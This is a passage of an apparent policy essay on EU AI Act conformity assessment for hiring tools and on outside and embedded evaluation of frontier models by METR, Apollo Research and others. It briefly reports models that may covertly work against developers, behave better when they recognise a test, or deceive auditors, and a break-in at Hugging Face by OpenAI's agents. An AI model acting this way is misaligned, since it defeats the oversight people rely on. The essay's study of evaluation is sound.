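A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which is either a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or any change to the tool's intended purpose. If the company started selling the tool for choosing whom to dismiss, it would have to assess it again. If the tool continues to learn from new applications, changes that the company set out beforehand in its technical file do not count as substantial modifications. The company could use this file to set limits, such as a maximum score gap for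 career breaks, but it could also describe the changes so broadly that almost anything fits. Under Annex VII, the notified body decides whether a change needs a new assessment, whereas under internal control the company decides this itself.

### A later start, and an exemption for older systems

The omnibus postponed the rules for all Annex III systems, including hiring tools, by 16 months. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act will take full effect only in 2028.

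Even then, the rules will not cover every system in use. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only once its design changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that this exemption applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If the software company sells one copy of the current ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years without assessing it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

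Legislators often exempt existing products from new rules because recalling them all would be disruptive. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every month. But it gives a company a reason to delay a thorough redesign, even one that would remove a penalty for career gaps, because the redesign could bring the whole tool under the Act.

### Late standards and unprepared assessors

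The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a harmonised standard, and their committees draft it. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, though an authority can still prove otherwise. If there is no suitable standard, the Commission can write common specifications, which have the same effect.

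The standards for high-risk AI are late. A draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, half a year after the Commission's original deadline for the whole set. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules in July 2026, they asked the Commission to have standards and other guidance ready "in due time" but set no date for the standards.

Without a standard, the maker of a ranking tool may still assess its own system, but it has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. The maker of a face recognition system cannot use internal control in that case and has to go to a notified body. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, all makers of face recognition systems will need outside assessors at the same time.

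There may not be enough assessors. The preamble to the omnibus mentions delays in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment, and no organisation can become a notified body under the Act until these are in place. Applicants must show competence for particular types of system, identified by a new list of codes. To assess software that recognises emotions on video, for example, an applicant would need one code for emotion recognition and one for image and video processing. Jacobs and colleagues report that the association of European accreditation bodies has recommended judging applicants by the general standard for product certifiers, because Annex VII covers the product as well as its management.

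The list has no code for hiring tools. A software company could hire a private auditor for an opinion on its ranking tool, but the auditor's report would not replace the company's own assessment.

The omnibus tries to speed up the assessment of regulated products. Certifiers that already assess medical devices or lifts can submit a single application where their sector's law allows it. Those that meet certain conditions on independence and competence may assess the AI in these products now, but must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules apply. But the article sets only the deadline for applying, so it could be argued that a certifier may continue while its application is pending. The Commission should settle this before manufacturers plan their assessments.

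### The dispute over self-assessment

According to the preamble to the original Act, self-assessment is justified because professional certifiers know product safety but have little experience with the different risks that other AI systems pose. The Act therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". On this view, the software company's engineers understand the ranking tool far better than a certifier who usually inspects lifts.

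Another argument against requiring certification by notified bodies is delay. If 2,000 hiring tools needed certificates and 20 notified bodies could each assess 25 a year, the last company would wait four years, and employers would keep using older tools in the meantime. Cost seems less important. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 to the cost of a system worth about €170,000, which is less than 5%. That looks low for a thorough examination, but even several times as much would be affordable for a tool that ranks hundreds of thousands of people.

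Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, generally approved of the draft Act and read it as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. But they wanted stronger safeguards around internal checks and asked legislators to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. The standards were supposed to provide those criteria.

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that relying heavily on harmonised standards and internal assessment could shift regulatory power to private actors and weaken democratic oversight. It calls for independent third-party audits of high-risk systems. Micklitz and Sartor's *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (2024) likewise describes the Act as privatising both law-making and enforcement within a broad public framework. It adds that the Act requires only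 the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the least strict of three levels of protection that lawyers traditionally distinguish.

Experts on a standards committee are well placed to decide how to measure a system's resistance to hacking, but whether a hiring tool may select 20% fewer qualified women than men is a political question. Companies can also afford to send more people to such committees than applicants' groups can. In 2025, the European Ombudsman opened a case on how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness when it adopts AI standards. Third-party audits would not solve these problems, because a notified body would judge the hiring tool by the same standards.

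The other main criticism is that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to apply for companies' data, so they depend on what companies choose to share. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) contrast this with the Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers apply for platforms' data. They cite Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, which was biased against immigrants, as an example of the potential harm, and want access to data and models at least for high-risk systems. They also define "third-party audit" more narrowly than most people do, excluding any auditor with a contract with the developer, so a notified body that the provider selects and pays would not qualify.

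They are right about the gap, but copying the Digital Services Act's platform rules would be difficult. Researchers' right to data under that act covers only a few dozen very large services, while a maker of hiring tools may have 15 employees and hold ten years of job applications. A first step would be to require every hiring tool's entry in the public database to include its results for men and women, age groups, and people with career breaks. Researchers could then see which tools to examine more closely without receiving any personal data.

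Self-assessment is easier to defend as a temporary measure than a permanent one. Certifiers will not gain experience with hiring tools unless the law requires outside assessment of some of these tools. The Commission already has the power to introduce that requirement, and could start with the most widely used tools.

### The PIP breast implants

Outside certification failed to catch a fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. Its auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, but never examined the business records or ordered tests of the implants. French public inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

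Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical device law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. The Court left national law to determine whether patients could claim compensation for a notified body's failure. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

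The affair shows that an assessor can follow procedure and still miss what the company actually sells. The software company could likewise show its assessor a well-documented version of the ranking tool and supply employers with a different one. After the scandal, the EU required unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and access to the provider's premises, but does not require any visit to be unannounced. It goes further than the old device law on testing, because a notified body that doubts the provider's tests must carry out its own.

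PIP involved deliberate fraud, so it cannot show how often notified bodies overlook honest mistakes. It is also not an argument for self-assessment, since a company willing to deceive its auditors would also sign a false declaration. It is, however, a good argument for unannounced checks on the version that customers use.

### What public authorities can demand

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products after they go on sale. It can demand the ranking tool's technical file and full access to the training and test data. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. General EU product law also lets such authorities inspect premises without warning and buy products under a false identity. An official could pose as an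 employer, buy the tool and run the journalist's paired applications through it. If the tool fails, the authority can order the company to correct it or take it off the market.

For some systems, the AI Office does this work instead, for example when one company has built both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office is also responsible for AI built into very large platforms. For that AI, the preamble to the omnibus makes the yearly platform audit the "first point of entry" for assessment. Those audits have revealed little about algorithms, so the AI Office should not wait for them.

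Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, can also obtain documents about a high-risk system. Since the omnibus, they have to request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. This spares companies duplicate requests but makes these bodies dependent on how quickly the market surveillance authority responds. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the system discriminates, they can ask that authority to organise a technical test. They can still use any powers they have under other laws to approach the company directly.

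Once the high-risk rules apply, the woman ranked 21st will be able to complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in her rejection. She will still have no right to see the technical file, so her complaint may be based on little more than suspicion.

It is unclear whether the authorities enforcing the Act will have enough staff. Member states were supposed to designate national authorities by August 2025, but almost a year later the European Parliament and Council were still citing delays in setting them up as a reason to postpone the rules. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not specify how many staff it should have. Micklitz and Sartor expect hundreds of national authorities to be involved and think they will need AI tools just to manage the information they exchange. In November 2026 civil society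 groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

An authority that inspected 60 of 3,000 registered systems a year would reach each one about once in 50 years, so it would do better to choose its targets. The public database gives it a list of registered hiring tools, which New York City never had, and it could start with the tools that rank the most people. Running the same few hundred paired applications through each of these tools would take far less time than reading their technical files, and the results would show which files are worth reading.

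## General-purpose models under the AI Act

The ranking tool may run on a language model that another company developed, and the AI Act regulates that model separately. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice for these models assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models if it stayed the same.

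### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and assess and reduce systemic risks. The article does not specify who must do the testing, so its wording would allow a provider to rely entirely on its own staff. The European Commission nevertheless reads the duty to assess risks broadly, treating external evaluators as a key element of it.

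The explicit requirement for outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, and those that do not sign must do so another way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Discrimination appears only among the examples of other risks to consider. Outside evaluators could therefore spend weeks testing the language model behind the ranking tool without checking how it treats career gaps, which would remain the job of the tool's maker.

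Signatories must have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, test a model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. One applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from minor differences, on benchmarks of both general and dangerous capabilities. A recent reference model must itself have completed the full risk assessment. This makes it hard for a company to avoid outside tests by improving its models in small steps and comparing each only with the one before. But a model that went on sale before the Code appeared can also serve as a reference, even if no outsider tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This gap matters less over time, because few companies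 will release a new flagship model that is no more capable than one from mid-2025.

The other exception applies when a provider looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The provider must start searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It may then release the model. An exception like this is necessary while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a provider could make its search fail by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The provider must justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, so the AI Office should ask to see those terms.

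### Access, time and publication under the Code

Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include white-box access, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and help from engineers. Under the Code, an evaluation time of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Without permission, the provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers, so it cannot use them to prepare its next model for the same test. Much of the list applies only "as appropriate", and the provider makes the first judgement of what is appropriate.

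Once a model is on the market, the European Commission's Code requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to a version with few safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, or delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Code sets no such limit for evaluators who test the model before release. The provider must attach any available reports from these evaluators to its own report to the AI Office, but only as far as confidentiality agreements allow. External evaluators who find a problem before release therefore have a weaker guarantee that they can publish it.

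The provider normally sends the AI Office its report by the day of release, with no redactions except those required by national security law. For each relevant evaluation, the report must contain at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers asked and how the model responded. Five examples can show what a test looked like, but they are too few to check its result. If a model gave a dangerous answer 10% of the time, the chance of seeing none in five examples would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it should do so when a result is close to the provider's own limit.

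### The AI Office's own powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office must first consult the board on which the member states sit. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

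Providers risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, and that the EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies how an evaluation works. The European Commission can request the model's source code and parameters, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret.

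The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and this leniency may be unavoidable while experienced evaluators are scarce. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, without a call for applications.

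In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach. In ordinary proceedings, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The Commission needs to be able to act quickly when a model could help someone build a weapon, but how well this power works will depend on the evidence available at short notice.

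The AI Office's published work on outside evaluation since August, including a report on how to score evaluators, is preparatory and describes no actual evaluations. The regulation does not require the Commission to announce evaluations, so one could be under way without the public knowing. Staffing may limit evaluations more than the law does, because even employee-level access is of little use to inspectors who do not know where to look. When the Code appeared, the chairs who had led its drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and urged the Commission to pay technical experts far more than usual.

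### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to models, staff and documents similar to an employee's. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for such evaluators. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. First, a company may use a model internally long before release, and a model that works against its developer could do damage then. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo Research adds that no test of a finished model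 could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does external evaluations and gains from demand for them, but its first two reasons hold regardless.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

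| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it did so and whether this affected important findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
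| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Independent, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
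| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

The evaluations differ widely in scope. Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to follow models from training to internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, from early December. Both periods are longer than the 20 business days in the Code, but the teams are small for companies of this size.

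Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the individual staff members. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce cautions that this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

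The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce can report what it finds in those models only to OpenAI, yet one of the main reasons for giving evaluators access is that models the public never sees may behave dangerously.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its announcement, which says that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but interviews are valuable partly because they reveal what the official account leaves out. Under such a rule, the auditor of the ranking tool could not have reported that a recruiter confirms whole pages of rejections on Friday afternoons unless the employer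 agreed or the logs showed it. Apollo Research may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators in September. He is right, judging by Transluce's own description of its terms. He also remarks that Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. This may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit because it is not designed to give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on.

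### What METR learned at Anthropic, and what readers could learn

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a good test of how much the public can learn from such assessments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

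METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed the uncertainty and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

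A factor of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed, and 2.9 that progress had nearly tripled, so the published range alone is too wide to establish the judgement of "about twice". METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the most informative material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

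Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than most, because if AI really is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how would be useful to every competitor, and a faster race could increase the very risks METR was there to assess. But Anthropic judged its own redactions, and readers cannot tell whether a given passage would have helped a rival or embarrassed the company. Full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. It would, however, have let other experts argue about the interpretations, which is how errors in this kind of estimate usually come to light.

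METR's access was most clearly useful for comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Given the uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, but a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was safely below two, and testing the finished models would not have corrected that impression.

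The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not prove that METR's review led to the statement.

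In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey it cited had too few participants and loosely framed questions. By November, METR could also offer an alternative estimate from internal data, which is far more useful than criticism alone to anyone deciding whether the company is close to a limit.

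### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues indicate how much confidence such an assessment deserves. They differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company to be honest.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of what the company states about the system | The peak of current practice |
| 2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
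| 3 | Less still, but the auditor cannot rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | No longer the company's honesty, because the auditor can rule out any deception that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments used only public information and products, which is not enough even for level 1, the peak of current practice.

The ranking tool illustrates why the upper levels are not yet achievable. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that the software company has no other version in use, that nobody has edited the logs, and that the model she tested is the one that scores applicants. At a leading AI company, she would also have to account for enormous amounts of computing power. Technical tools for these checks, such as sealed processors and cryptographic proofs, do not yet work at that scale. Companies would also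 have to give auditors access to almost everything they do, for years. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and the companies themselves to pay for research and trials that would make this possible.

The scale predates the embedded arrangements, so placing them on it requires inference. METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. METR had the deep access of level 2, including internal data, interviews and a private report, and did its own calculations, but it covered one question, whereas a level 2 audit looks at risks across the company. Apollo Research's pilot covers training, testing and internal use, so it could come close to level 2 if OpenAI grants most of the access Apollo needs. Transluce's six weeks fit level 1 better, and Goodfire's work is hard to place. None of them comes near level 3, because in each one a company determined to mislead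 its evaluators might well succeed by withholding a model or a set of logs.

### The workshop in January 2027

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, lists many of the points that the first contracts left to the companies.

The AI Office asks what qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond the general criteria it has already discussed, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks how to credit work that confidentiality agreements keep secret, which is difficult because the most experienced evaluators may have the least to show. Its list for access includes internal-only models, training data, incident records and even advance notice of new training methods. The AI Office also asks who should settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the scope midway.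 For publication, it asks on what grounds and for how long a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if the missing material affects the conclusions. Requiring that disclosure would be a modest step, because METR and Transluce have already secured the right to make it.

The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. The AI Office particularly welcomes proposals from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or soon will. As with the July workshop, the Office should also hear from people who have no contracts to protect.

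A workshop cannot create a legal duty, but its results could affect how the existing law is applied. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Code commits signatories to the same standard. If the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risks, a provider that refused to host evaluators would have to explain why its own methods were as good.

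### Should embedding become a legal expectation?

One argument for a legal expectation is that voluntary promises are weak. OpenAI's first agreements offer less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier, and EU law does not specifically oblige a company to renew such agreements after an unwelcome report. Companies that never invite anyone in escape scrutiny altogether, although they may need it most. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum therefore calls on all leading AI companies to embed several organisations each, with access equal to that of their own highly privileged staff. It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their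 findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A regulator could affect all three conditions.

However, there may be too few people to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading companies' own association, said that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that there are no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so assessors may design their research inconsistently. Its members have an interest in avoiding a legal duty, but the shortage is real. If ten companies each hosted two teams of six, they would need 120 evaluators with rare skills and no serious conflicts of interest. METR is already working at two of the companies. If the duty came too early, companies might use whichever evaluators were available, and a weak team's report could reassure people more than it should.

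Compulsion could also make insiders less frank. An engineer may speak openly to a researcher whose report will help the company fix a problem, but not to one whose notes could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. Each outsider with access to an unreleased model is also another person whom a thief or a foreign government could target. Evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may begin to share their assumptions.

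The objections about capacity and security justify starting with the few companies whose models are most capable, but they hardly justify letting those companies set the terms. The Code already requires a provider to bring in outside evaluators or explain to the AI Office why it could not. Applying the same principle to embedding would be a suitably cautious rule. The AI Office could also expect companies to leave every embedded evaluator free to disclose which requests the company refused, and to give the Office a complete copy of the report. In METR's case, officials could then have checked whether the redacted evidence supported "about twice" without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.
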